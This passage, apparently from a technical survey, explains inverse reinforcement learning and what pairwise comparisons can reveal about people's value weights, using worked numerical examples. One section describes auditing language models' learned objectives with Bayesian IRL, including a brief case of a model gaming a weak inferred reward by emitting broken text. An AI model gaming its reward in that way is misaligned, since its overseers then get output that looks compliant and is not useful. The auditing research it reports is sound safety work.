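The weights follow from the ratios of the shares. Comparing A with C gives w₁ − w₂ = ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69, and comparing B with C gives 0.6w₁ − 0.4w₂ = ln(0.1/0.3) = −1.10. The solution is w₁ = −6.9 for health and w₂ = −7.6 for savings.

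Both weights are negative because so few residents chose B, the programme with the highest combined score. If residents chose at random, the two scores of the chosen programme would sum to 1.067 on average, but the observed average is 1.02. The model can lower this average only by penalising high scores.

The fit is perfect, but its predictions are absurd. Suppose the town adds a programme D that scores only 0.2 on both attributes. Nobody with a weight w between 0 and 1 would choose D, since B is better on both, yet the fitted weights predict that D would get 97% of first choices.

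Pooling the residents is a mistake, as in the logit with one shared weight, because IRL normally assumes that a single decision-maker, or several with the same reward function, produced all the behaviour.

### Bayesian IRL

Bayesian IRL produces a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single estimate. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir combined it with a model called Boltzmann rationality, in which

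P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′))

Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then acting optimally, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. If someone takes actions a₁, a₂ and so on in states s₁, s₂ and so on, Bayes' rule gives

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × ...

P(R) is the prior, and the result is called the posterior.

Suppose that, for one resident of the town, the prior for w is uniform between 0 and 1 and β is 10. If the resident chooses A once, the posterior mean is 0.78, and there is an 87% probability that w is above 0.6. If the resident chooses A ten times in a row, the posterior mean rises to 0.90.

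The later choices add information only because of the assumed randomness. In this model, a resident with w = 0.7 chooses A 72% of the time and has about a 4% chance of choosing it ten times in a row, so ten straight choices of A suggest a higher w. If people in fact always choose their favourite, a resident with w = 0.7 would also choose A every time, and the ten choices would show only that w is above 0.6. The analyst would then be too confident that this resident cares about almost nothing but health.

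The spread of the posterior describes uncertainty about one person or one shared reward function, not differences between people.

### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Behaviour over time is more ambiguous than a single choice, because the analyst also has to decide which step in the sequence to credit for the outcome.

Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference if the process never ends or if every trajectory has the same length, but it can matter otherwise. Suppose the official's decision problem ends when a scheme begins, and we subtract 1 from every reward. The small scheme is now worth −0.5. The pilot is worth −1 and the full scheme 0, so the pilot route is worth −1 in total and the official should take the small scheme. The constant also matters in the grid example. If the weights were positive, the best policy would be to avoid the end and keep collecting rewards.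 The person heads for the end, so the weights are not positive.

Multiplying every reward by a positive number never changes which policy is optimal, but when choices are noisy it changes how often a person picks the best action. If β is 1, the pilot route's advantage of 0.4 gives the official a 60% chance of choosing it. Doubling all the rewards raises this to 69%, and so would doubling β. As with the scale of a logit, the analyst can therefore identify the size of the rewards only if they already know β.

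Potential shaping is a less obvious ambiguity, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Give every state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the rewards to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory, every potential except the initial state's is added once and subtracted once, and the discounting makes the two terms cancel. The initial state's potential remains, but it is the same for every policy. For the official, let the state after the pilot have a potential of 1 and all other states 0.

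| | Original reward | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Small scheme | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pilot year | 0 | 0.9 |
| Full scheme | 1 | 0 |
| Pilot route in total, γ = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Pilot route in total, γ = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

With γ at 0.9, the two rewards lead to the same behaviour, even though the original official wants the full scheme and the official with the reshaped reward wants only the pilot. If γ fell to 0.4, the original official would adopt the small scheme, while the other would still run the pilot.

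Skalse and Abate prove exactly how much ambiguity remains under the standard models of behaviour. For Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy policies with known parameters, two reward functions lead to the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. For example, if a pilot succeeds half the time, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure has the same effect as 0.5 in both cases.

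Neither change affects how the reward function ranks policies in the original environment, so in theory unlimited data from such a person would be enough for the analyst to compare policies there. Optimal behaviour reveals much less. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who always picks a when b and c are also available. The person must like a at least as much as the others, but the choices don't show whether b is better than c. Skalse and Abate show that if a person has several equally good actions and uses only one, the analyst cannot even recover the full set of optimal policies.

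A reward function learned in one environment may be useless in another. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. If the probabilities or the discount factor change at all, then the set of rewards that fit the old behaviour contains pairs whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to it. (For the discount factor, this requires that actions have some effect on what happens next.)

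A tiny change can have such a large effect because the set includes extreme rewards. A reward of a million for success and minus a million for failure averages zero if both are equally likely, but it averages 20,000 if the probability of success rises to 51%. The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't establish how badly a typical learned reward would transfer.

Value weights are also less ambiguous than arbitrary reward functions. If the only attributes are the health and savings that a scheme produces, the pilot year scores zero on both, and no choice of weights can give it a reward of 0.9. A short list of attributes therefore rules out most potential shaping. However, the analyst will misinterpret an official who values the pilot itself, perhaps because it creates jobs.

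### Several environments or several experts

Observing the same person in different circumstances can remove some of the ambiguity. The official's two possible rewards fit equally well when γ is 0.9, but changing γ to 0.4 would distinguish them. According to Skalse and Abate, Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity for maximum-entropy policies, and Metelli and colleagues extended this to environments with constraints in 2023.

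A formula in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) helps to explain how this works. For a policy π that stays the same over time and has α = 1, every reward that explains it has the form

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where v can be any function of the state. The analyst can choose the value of every state freely and still find a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly.

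Suppose two experts share a reward function but face different probabilities or have different discount factors. Each has a formula of this kind with its own v, and both formulas must give the same r. This gives one equation for each combination of state and action, with two unknowns for each state, so 10 states and 4 actions give 40 equations in 20 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward function up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour if the process never ends.

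Two experts with the same reward, environment and discount factor have the same policy, so the second only enlarges the sample. The method also depends on the experts having the same values. If they don't, the equations will usually have no exact solution, and an approximate solution may not describe either expert's values.

### Values or mistakes

These results assume that the analyst knows how people turn their values into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann asked in 2018 what happens if the analyst has to learn this from the same behaviour. The difficulty arises even when a resident of the town chooses A.

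| What the resident values | How the resident chooses |
|---|---|
| Only health | Picks the best programme |
| Only savings | Picks the worst programme |
| Nothing | Picks A out of habit |

Observing more choices would not reveal what someone values, because every pattern of behaviour fits many combinations of values and decision rules. If the town withdraws A, someone who values health and picks the best programme will choose B, and so will someone who values savings and picks the worst. A suitable habit can also explain any choice.

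Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with such problems, isn't enough. In Skalse and Abate's summary of the proof, a learner that looks for the simplest combination of values and decision rule will always have degenerate solutions available. A rule that picks the worst option is hardly more complicated than one that picks the best, so simplicity gives no strong reason to reject the first rule.

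One reply is to learn the decision rule and the rewards in separate steps. Shah and colleagues tested this in 2019 but found significant practical difficulties. Other researchers build known human tendencies into the model. Evans and colleagues allowed for people who give too much weight to the immediate future, and Singh and colleagues allowed for different attitudes to risk. Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve.

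Analysts therefore need assumptions that go beyond behaviour, but some are easy to accept. Hardly anyone would believe that the resident wants savings and systematically picks the worst programme. It is harder to choose between two explanations when both are plausible. A smoker may value the pleasure of smoking more than health, or may value health more and fail to act on it. Assuming that people are mostly rational doesn't settle which is true. Asking the smoker would help, and people in the study by Morris and colleagues reported their own weights fairly accurately. But the analyst then has to assume that the smoker's answer is honest and well informed.

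### How wrong the model can be

Skalse and Abate also work out which errors in the model of behaviour are harmless. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality will still recover the correct optimal policies if the person takes every action with some probability and takes the best actions most often. That requirement is fairly mild, but to recover the correct ranking of all policies, the person must be Boltzmann-rational, and the analyst can be wrong only about β. The same holds for the maximum-entropy model and its parameter α. If the analyst assumes that people always act optimally, no error is harmless.

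Errors about the discount factor or the environment are more serious, and none of the three models is robust to them in general. Suppose the official has a γ of 0.4. The full scheme is worth 1, but a year's delay reduces this to 0.4, so the official adopts the small scheme, which is worth 0.5. An analyst who assumes a γ of 0.9 will conclude that the full scheme is worth at most 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, when the official actually considers it twice as good as the small one.

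A wrong model of the environment has similar effects. If the official believes pilots usually fail, choosing the small scheme reflects this belief rather than a lack of interest in the full scheme. Analysts can measure attributes and ask about beliefs, but they rarely know either exactly.

### Comparing segments of behaviour

Researchers often show people two short segments of behaviour, such as video clips of a robot, and ask which is better. The usual model is a logit in which the utility of a segment is the sum of its rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox and colleagues argue that people instead consider each segment's regret, meaning how far it departs from optimal behaviour.

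Suppose the official can also wait a year and then face the same choice again. Waiting and running the pilot both have a reward of 0, so a model based on sums predicts that people will be indifferent between a clip of waiting and a clip of the pilot. But with γ at 0.9, waiting reduces the official's prospects from 0.9 to 0.81, a regret of 0.09, while the pilot has a regret of 0, so people who can see where each action leads will prefer the pilot.

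An analyst who assumes that people compare sums would have to explain this preference by giving the pilot year a reward of its own. If the full scheme also keeps its reward, a planner that uses the fitted function will count the full scheme's benefit twice.

Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's actual preferences better than sums of rewards did, and that the reward functions they learned with it led to better policies. A disadvantage of regret is that potential shaping doesn't change it, so if people judge by regret, their comparisons leave the same ambiguity as their actions. Shaping does change the sums of rewards in segments that end in different states, so comparisons of sums could reveal which reward function is correct.

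### Recovering the weights of simulated agents

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested how well IRL recovers known value weights. They simulated agents whose reward is a weighted sum of scores on several values. They first learned how each action scores on each value, which they call the grounding and assume to be the same for everybody. They then learned each agent's weights from its behaviour.

One simulation modelled a firefighter in a burning high-rise, using 1,200 states, 7 actions and two values. "Professionalism" meant following good practice, such as having the right equipment before containing a fire, and "proximity" meant saving lives above all else. The other simulation modelled drivers in a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai, who cared about sustainability (low fuel use), comfort (lower speeds) and efficiency (short travel times).

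For the grounding, the researchers trained neural networks on 10,000 pairs of trajectories per value in the firefighter simulation and 7,000 in the road network. They labelled each pair with an exact number for how much better one trajectory was on that value, which they calculated from the true scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. The networks matched the true scores on at least 98.7% of new comparisons in the firefighter simulation and on all of them in the road network.

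They inferred the weights with maximum-entropy IRL. It recovered all six firefighters' weights to within about 0.002, even with the learned grounding. It was less successful with the ten drivers, five of whom are shown in the table. The table lists the weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency, and its last column gives the share of 1,000 random pairs of trajectories that the recovered weights ranked correctly.

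| True weights | Recovered weights | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.41, 0.02, 0.57 | 98.1% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |

The recovered weights reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly, apart from ties between equally good routes. The first driver does not care about sustainability, but the method gave it a weight of 0.15 because fast roads also save fuel. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the errors in the weights to this correlation between sustainability and efficiency, which lets one weight compensate for the other.

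The drivers' perfect reliability probably contributed as well. The firefighters acted with some randomness, so the exact frequencies of their actions showed how strong their preferences were. The drivers always took the best route, so their choices gave only inequalities for the weights, just as choosing A in the town shows only that w is above 0.6.

Such errors do little harm while the correlation lasts, as the high percentages in the table show. They would matter more if the roads or vehicles changed so that the fastest routes used the most fuel. A planner with the recovered weights would then sometimes send the first driver on a slower route to save fuel, which the driver doesn't care about.

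These conditions were favourable because the firefighters behaved exactly as the method assumes and, in both simulations, the algorithm received the agents' complete policies instead of a limited sample of trajectories. People also cannot supply exact numbers for 10,000 comparisons, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest approximating them from ratings on a simple scale. They say that experiments with real data on sequential decisions have yet to be done.

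### Auditing the objectives of language models

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied Bayesian IRL to language models to find out what objective a model had acquired in training and how certain an auditor could be about it. To test the method on a known objective, they trained several small and medium-sized models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then paired short continuations of the same prompts, one from the trained model and one from the original.

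The analysis treats each continuation as a single decision, so its likelihood is the Bradley-Terry model again. If φ is the list of features that a language model computes from a text, and Δφ is the difference between the features of the trained model's text and those of the original model's text, then

P(trained model's text is better | θ) = σ(α θ·Δφ)

Here σ is the logistic function, θ contains the reward weights, and α is a fixed scale. The prior for each weight is a normal distribution centred on zero. Bou and colleagues approximated the posterior with independent normal distributions and updated it in five rounds, using each round's posterior as the prior for the next.

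With Llama-3.2-1B, the inferred reward was higher for the trained model's text in 75% of pairs, and with the larger Llama-3.1-8B in 77%. In a similar test with helpfulness as the objective, the figure was about 73% for both models. When Bou and colleagues trained the original model with the inferred reward from the second round or later, its toxicity fell about as much as with the real classifier. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing broken fragments of text.

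The evidence about uncertainty is weaker. Bou and colleagues found that the posterior became much narrower over the five rounds, which they interpret as a reduction in ambiguity. But a posterior normally narrows as data accumulate, even if the model of behaviour is wrong. The five rounds produced a far narrower posterior than a single round of inference did, without improving accuracy on pairs (75%, compared with 76% for the single round). The approximation also treats the weights as independent. If two features usually occur together, as speed and low fuel use did on the simulated roads, the data may determine only their combined effect, and independent distributions will make each weight look more certain than it is.

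Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty of a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from how the variance is calculated. When the weights are independent, the variance of the reward is the sum of the squared features, each multiplied by the variance of its weight, so it grows with distance whether or not the inferred reward is correct.

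In a more demanding test, Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect which outputs came from them. They measured success by the probability that a randomly chosen affected output ranks above an unaffected one, so guessing would score 0.5. The toxicity classifier scored at most 0.58 and the average inferred reward about 0.7, while the uncertainty in the reward, measured by its variance, scored 0.86 to 0.88. An auditor could therefore use the variance as a warning that a text is unusual and the inferred objective is unreliable on it.

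## What the judgments can and cannot determine about a population

Even complete knowledge of one person's behaviour can leave several reward functions possible, such as those that differ only by potential shaping. A similar problem arises when inferring a population's distribution of weights from a panel's answers. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, assuming the model is correct. If several values would remain possible, they form the identified set.

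### The range of possible averages

If the town's residents always choose their favourite programme, a distribution of w reproduces their first choices whenever it puts 0.3 of its mass below 0.4, 0.1 between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.6 above 0.6. The mean is lowest when every resident sits at the bottom of their interval, and highest when everyone sits at the top:

lowest mean = 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40

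highest mean = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.78

All values in between are possible too. The means of 0.59 from probabilistic inversion and 0.67 from the logit with two types both lie in this range, so we cannot tell from the first choices which is closer to the truth. Allowing for random errors in people's choices could widen this range but not narrow it, because choice without errors is a special case of choice with errors.

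The first choices reveal even less about how divided the town is. The standard deviation of w could be as low as 0.09, with nearly everyone close to the middle, or as high as 0.45, with most residents caring about only one of the two attributes.

The judgments still identify some useful quantities. Exactly 60% of residents prefer A to B, and 70% prefer B to C, so the town doesn't need to know the mean weight to vote on either pair. The identified set for the share who prefer A to C is 60% to 70%.

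The same approach works for rankings in general. According to *Attention Overload* (2021), the distributions over rankings that fit a given set of choice shares form a polytope, a region with flat sides. An analyst can therefore find the exact limits on the share of people with a given preference by minimising and maximising that share over the region.

### Questions that narrow the range

Suppose a programme E is added that scores 0.8 on both attributes. Its utility is 0.8 for everybody, so a resident prefers A to E if their w is above 0.8. If 30 of the 100 residents do, the 60 who chose A first split into 30 with w between 0.6 and 0.8 and 30 with w above 0.8. The lowest possible mean of w rises to 0.46 and the highest falls to 0.72.

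To see why this question works so well, note that each group of residents adds its share times the length of its interval to the width of the range:

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12 + 0.02 + 0.24 = 0.38

A new question splits one interval in two, and the answers show which of the shorter pieces each resident in it belongs to. Comparing A with E splits the interval that contributes most to the range. The split is at the midpoint, so it halves that interval's contribution of 0.24 however the residents answer. Comparing A with C splits the middle interval at 0.5, which halves the smallest contribution and narrows the range by only 0.01.

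| Questions | Points at which they cut the scale of w | Width of the range for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| First choice among A, B and C | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.38 |
| Full ranking of A, B and C | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.37 |
| First choice, and A against E | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.26 |
| A against nine programmes worth 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 to everyone | 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 | 0.10 |

Asking more people the original question does not add any cuts, so the range from 0.40 to 0.78 stays just as wide. A larger sample only makes the estimate of each end more precise. The standard error of each end is about 0.03 with a random sample of 100 residents and would be 0.003 with 10,000.

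The analyst could also ask each resident what score a programme would need, the same on both attributes, to be exactly as good as A. Each answer is that resident's w, so in theory this question identifies the whole distribution. However, Sun and colleagues found anchoring in answers to this kind of question.

### Choices from menus and full rankings

The town is an easy case because, under the linear model, one number determines a resident's whole ranking. Without that model, even complete data on what people choose from every possible menu may not be enough to determine how rankings are distributed across the population.

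According to *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models* (2020), Block and Marschak showed in 1960 that choice shares fit a random utility model, in which utilities vary at random, exactly when some distribution over complete rankings could have produced them. But several distributions may produce the same shares. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) credits Fishburn with demonstrating this in 1998.

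In a group choosing among apples, pears, carrots and leeks, everyone might prefer both fruits to both vegetables, while half prefer apples to pears and half prefer carrots to leeks. The people who prefer apples may be the same people who prefer carrots, or they may prefer leeks. The share of people choosing each food from any menu is the same in both cases, because everyone chooses a fruit when there is one, and choices from a menu with only vegetables give no information about fruit. To tell the cases apart, the analyst needs either full rankings or two answers from the same person.

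With only three options this cannot happen. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use the identity

share ranking i, j, k = share preferring j to k − share choosing j from all three

With three options i, j and k, everyone who prefers j to k either puts j first or ranks the options i, j, k. The share of people with the ranking i, j, k is therefore the share who choose j over k minus the share who choose j from all three. The same calculation applies to every ranking, so choices from pairs and from the full set give the shares of all six.

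Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that choices between pairs of options are not enough to identify a correlated probit model, in which utilities have a joint normal distribution. For any such model with at least three options, infinitely many others give the same choice probabilities for every pair. The proof is simplest when all the mean utilities are zero. The difference between any two utilities is symmetric around zero in that case, so every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are.

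Choices among three options do depend on the correlations. Take the car and the two buses again, and give all three utilities a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let ρ be the correlation between the buses, and let the car's utility be independent of both. The share who choose the car from all three is

¼ + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2)/(2π)

| Correlation between the buses | Car preferred to either bus | Car chosen from all three |
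|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 43% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices identify all the means and correlations of a correlated probit, for any number of options. They solve the problem for each set of three, then combine the solutions using the pairs that the sets share. They can estimate the model from far fewer than all the possible sets of three, because the number of sets required grows roughly with the square of the number of options rather than its cube.

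This result depends on the convention that each person's utilities add up to zero. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues impose it because adding the same random amount to all of a person's utilities raises the correlations without changing any choice.

### How attributes help

Pairwise comparisons can reveal much more when the analyst knows the options' attributes and can design new options. Lin gives a short proof for people who choose between lotteries by maximising expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its prizes' utilities, each multiplied by the prize's probability. This is the linear value model with probabilities as scores and utilities as weights, so the argument also applies to that model.

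Imagine that outcomes have four attributes and the weights add up to 1. An outcome that scores 1 on the first attribute and 0 on the others has utility w₁. If people compare it with an outcome that scores c on everything, the share who prefer it is the share with w₁ above c. Varying c traces out the whole distribution of w₁. An outcome that scores 1 on the first two attributes gives the distribution of w₁ + w₂ in the same way. The analyst can then calculate the covariance from

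Cov(w₁, w₂) = ½(Var(w₁ + w₂) − Var(w₁) − Var(w₂))

These questions can even go to different people. In general, we can use suitable pairs to find the distribution of every weighted sum of the weights. By the Cramér-Wold theorem, these distributions together determine the joint distribution of the weights.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' result does not contradict this, because their model gives every option its own free utility. Comparing two options then shows only how often the difference between their utilities is above zero. When options are described by attributes, the analyst can also learn how often a weighted sum is above 0.1, 0.2 and so on.

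The argument assumes an unlimited supply of well-chosen pairs, people who choose without error, and the right utility function. Lin finds that even a modest change to the utility function can prevent identification. The distribution of preferences is still identified if people also differ in how much they dislike disappointing results, which adds one parameter per person. But under weighted expected utility, another modest extension, which gives each prize a weight as well as a utility, the distribution is identified with three prizes but not with four or more.

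Linking each person's answers across questions can make up for some of this. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) finds that, for choices between lotteries with three prizes, data on how the same people choose from several menus improve identification. If the model restricts preferences enough, a few menus suffice.

### Firm opinions, noise and forced answers

So far, we have assumed that everyone has a strict preference and states it correctly. Without these assumptions, an even split can have quite different causes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study what can be learned from comparisons when people must pick one of two options and the analyst doesn't know who gave which answer.

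Three quantities describe the answers to a question. A preference for the first option counts as +1, a preference for the second as −1, and no preference as 0. The average over everyone is μ. Each person has their own average, which they would reach if they answered the question many times, and the variance of these personal averages is τ, the persistent disagreement. The share of answers that express no preference is α.

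If people without a preference pick at random, the share choosing the first option is (1 + μ)/2. The data therefore identify μ, but α and τ can take any values that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

When the answers split 50–50, μ is zero and the possibilities include three extreme cases.

| What people are like | τ | α |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, preferring each option half the time | 0 | 0 |
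| Half firmly prefer one option and half firmly prefer the other | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires an answer | 0 | 1 |

No statistical test on such data could distinguish the three cases, however many people answer. But the right response depends on which case holds. In the second, the groups might need different options, while in the third, either option would do.

Asking the same person twice identifies τ. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

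τ = 2 × (disagreement between two people − disagreement between one person's two answers)

Suppose 70% of the town's residents choose A over C, so μ is 0.4. Two residents picked at random disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If 10% of residents change their answer when asked again, τ is 2 × (0.42 − 0.10) = 0.64. If nobody changed their answer, τ would be 0.84, its maximum.

Repeating the question does not by itself show why 10% of residents changed their answer. Perhaps 20% have no preference and toss a mental coin each time, in which case half of them will switch. Or perhaps every resident has a preference but some waver. The analyst can distinguish these cases by letting people abstain, which reveals α directly. In simulations built to match their theorems, Saravanan and colleagues could reliably separate wavering, firm disagreement and missing preferences only by combining repeats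 with an option to abstain.

Both results rest on assumptions that may fail in a survey. If people remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, all disagreement will look persistent. And if people without a preference tend to pick the option on the left, even μ is no longer identified.

In the studies of diseases and health states, the researchers used repeated pairs to check consistency. These pairs could also help estimate how much of a panel's disagreement is persistent.

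### How many repeats an average requires

The quantity μ depends on how many people prefer an option, not on how strongly they prefer it. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study what is needed to find the option with the highest average utility. They assume that each person has their own utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model with a known scale β that is the same for everyone.

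One answer per person can point in the wrong direction. Let β be 5, and compare two possible populations:

| Population | Answers favouring the first option | Average utility difference |
|---|---|---|
| 80% prefer the first option by 0.2, and 20% prefer the second by 1 | 59% | −0.04 |
| Everyone prefers the first option by 0.07 | 59% | +0.07 |

With one answer from each person, nobody can tell these populations apart. If each person answers twice, 68% of the first population and 51% of the second will give the same answer both times.

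The number of repeats matters because the analyst has to convert each person's answers into a utility difference before averaging. With few repeats, the conversion is biased, and adding people does not remove the bias. Suppose the true difference is 1, the largest possible. If the analyst estimates it by maximum likelihood and caps estimates at 1, any error is an underestimate. Aiyer and Shao show that the number of repeats this method requires grows at least as fast as 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility the analyst wants to detect.

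Their improved method uses the series

ln(p/(1 − p)) = Σ (pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ)/k, for k = 1, 2, 3, ...

where p is the probability that the person chooses the first option. The left side is the person's utility difference times β. If the person chooses the first option W times out of d, the method estimates the left side by

(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(d − W))

On average, this exactly equals the sum of the first d terms of the series. The missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows, so the required number of repeats grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better in general. Another of their methods randomly varies the number of repeats and needs only a constant number per person on average.

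The series for the logarithm converges slowly for people who are nearly certain of their choice, so estimating it can take many repeats. In the first population, the 80% with a mild preference have a true value of 1 on the left side of the formula, and ten repeats give 0.99 on average. The other 20% have a true value of −5, but ten repeats give only −2.86. The estimated average difference is then +0.04 rather than −0.04, so the method still favours the wrong option. It takes about 40 repeats for the average estimate to turn negative.

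Real data sets fall far short of that. Aiyer and Shao note that LM Arena, a website where people compare the answers of language models, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. That is an average of fewer than three votes per user, and they were not repeats of one comparison. The assumption that β is known is also strong. Repeats determine only the product of β and the utility difference, so the preferences of more reliable people will look stronger.

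### Rating anchors

Ratings, such as the labels that Fang and colleagues add to their reward models, can provide what comparisons leave out. Call the low and high quality thresholds t₁ and t₂, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which the cumulative normal distribution equals the shares that exceed each threshold. If a response's utility is normally distributed, then

standard deviation = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂)

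mean = t₁ + z₁ × standard deviation

In the town, one such question compares A with a programme that has the same utility for everyone, such as B, which is worth 0.6 to all residents. The comparison with E served as an anchor at 0.8.

Two anchors fix two points of the distribution of A's utility, and they identify the whole distribution only if it is normal. The first choices show that A's utility exceeds 0.4 for 70% of residents and 0.6 for 60%. Fang and colleagues' formulas turn these shares into a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.74. That mean is above 0.78, the highest the data allow, and the fitted curve puts more than half of the residents below 0 or above 1.

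Anchors also require everyone to use the thresholds in the same way. If some people call a response good when others with the same utility would call it average, the ratings mix differences in preference with differences in how people use the words.

### Differences that people overlook

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds another reason why a comparison may split evenly. The options may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that few people notice. For example, an answer from a language model may be fluent but contain an error that takes an hour to find. Xing's model is

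log-odds of choosing i over j = η + β(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)

where R is the value a person would give each option after careful thought, β is the attention that the comparison receives, and η is a default tendency, such as picking the longer answer. Both β and η can differ between pairs.

Shares from comparisons cannot separate R, attention and η. For any values of R and any levels of attention, the analyst can choose an η for each pair so that the model reproduces every share exactly. If the analyst assumes that every η is zero, the comparisons still determine at most the order of the R values, because any values that agree with the majority in each pair will fit, given the right levels of attention.

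A standard Bradley-Terry model can even get the order wrong. In an example from Xing, options X, Y and Z have values of 2, 1 and 0. People look closely only at the comparison of Y with Z, where 88% choose Y. X wins each of its comparisons with 60% of the choices. The majority chooses the higher-valued option in every pair, but the model ranks Y above X. When all pairs are equally common, it ranks options by their average share of wins, which is 64% for Y and 60% for X.

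Repeating the question does not solve this problem, since people who overlook a difference once will probably overlook it again. More answers help only if people give the difference some attention, and halving their attention quadruples the number of answers needed to tell which option is better. Xing suggests that response times and eye movements could help, and illustrates this with data from a perceptual task.

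As evidence for limited attention, Xing tests whether log-odds sum to zero around cycles of options, as the Bradley-Terry model requires. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing language models, violate this condition by more than chance would explain. But people who pay full attention and disagree can produce the same pattern. In Neslo's example of a car and two bus lines, all commuters had strict preferences and the log-odds still did not sum to zero. The votes are therefore evidence against a single shared utility function, but not specifically for limited attention.

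Value weights have the same ambiguity. A resident who ignores savings because the figures are in an appendix makes the same choices as one who doesn't care about savings. The weights inferred from such choices may predict similar choices well, but they would mislead a planner who wanted to know what residents would choose if they had read the appendix.

### Weight distributions in the mixed logit

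The mixed logit allows both varied weights and random errors, so it requires more informative data than a model with only one of them. In the town, two pairs of types with different mean weights fitted the three response shares equally well. Data with more varied attributes are more informative. According to *Irregular Identification of Structural Models with Nonparametric Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2020), Fox and colleagues proved in 2012 that the weight distribution in a mixed logit is identified without assuming it belongs to a particular family, such as the normal.

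However, the same paper shows that the distribution's quantiles, and the share of people whose weight is below a given value, can be identified only "irregularly" in this case. Four times as much data usually halves an estimator's error, but no well-behaved estimator of these quantities improves that fast.

This is because random errors blur the details of how w is distributed. In one town, w is spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8. In another, half the residents have a w of 0.6 and half have 0.8. If residents never made errors, comparing A with a programme worth slightly more than 0.6 to everyone would easily distinguish the towns, because nearly all residents of the first town but only half of the second would choose A. With logit errors and a scale of 10, the shares choosing A in the two towns never differ by more than 3 percentage points, whichever equal-score programme the analyst compares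 with A.

Averages of the weights across a population are easier to recover than their full distribution. *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* (2020) gives conditions under which certain moments of the weights, such as means and covariances, are identified without assuming a family of distributions. If the weights are normally distributed, their means and covariances determine the whole distribution, but otherwise different distributions can have the same means and covariances.

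### The links that probabilistic inversion drops

When researchers use probabilistic inversion on a panel, they usually fit a separate table of shares for each group of outcomes. In the disease study, for instance, one constraint was that 2 of the 11 experts ranked the sixth disease as the least severe in the second group. The fit did not use those two experts' identities, their rankings of the other diseases in the group, or their answers in other groups.

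For example, suppose the town's residents also care about safety, so that each has three weights that add up to 1. The analyst asks each resident whether they would prefer a programme that scores 1 on health and 0 on the rest to one that scores 0.3 on everything, then asks the same about a programme that scores 1 on savings and 0 on the rest. A yes to the first question means that the weight on health is above 0.3, and a yes to the second means the same for savings. Half the residents say yes to each question. The table shows two towns that both fit these shares, alongside the result of probabilistic inversion starting from a uniform distribution over all possible sets of three weights.

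| Answers | First town | Second town | Starting distribution | Fitted by IPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 50% | 0% | 16% | 17% |
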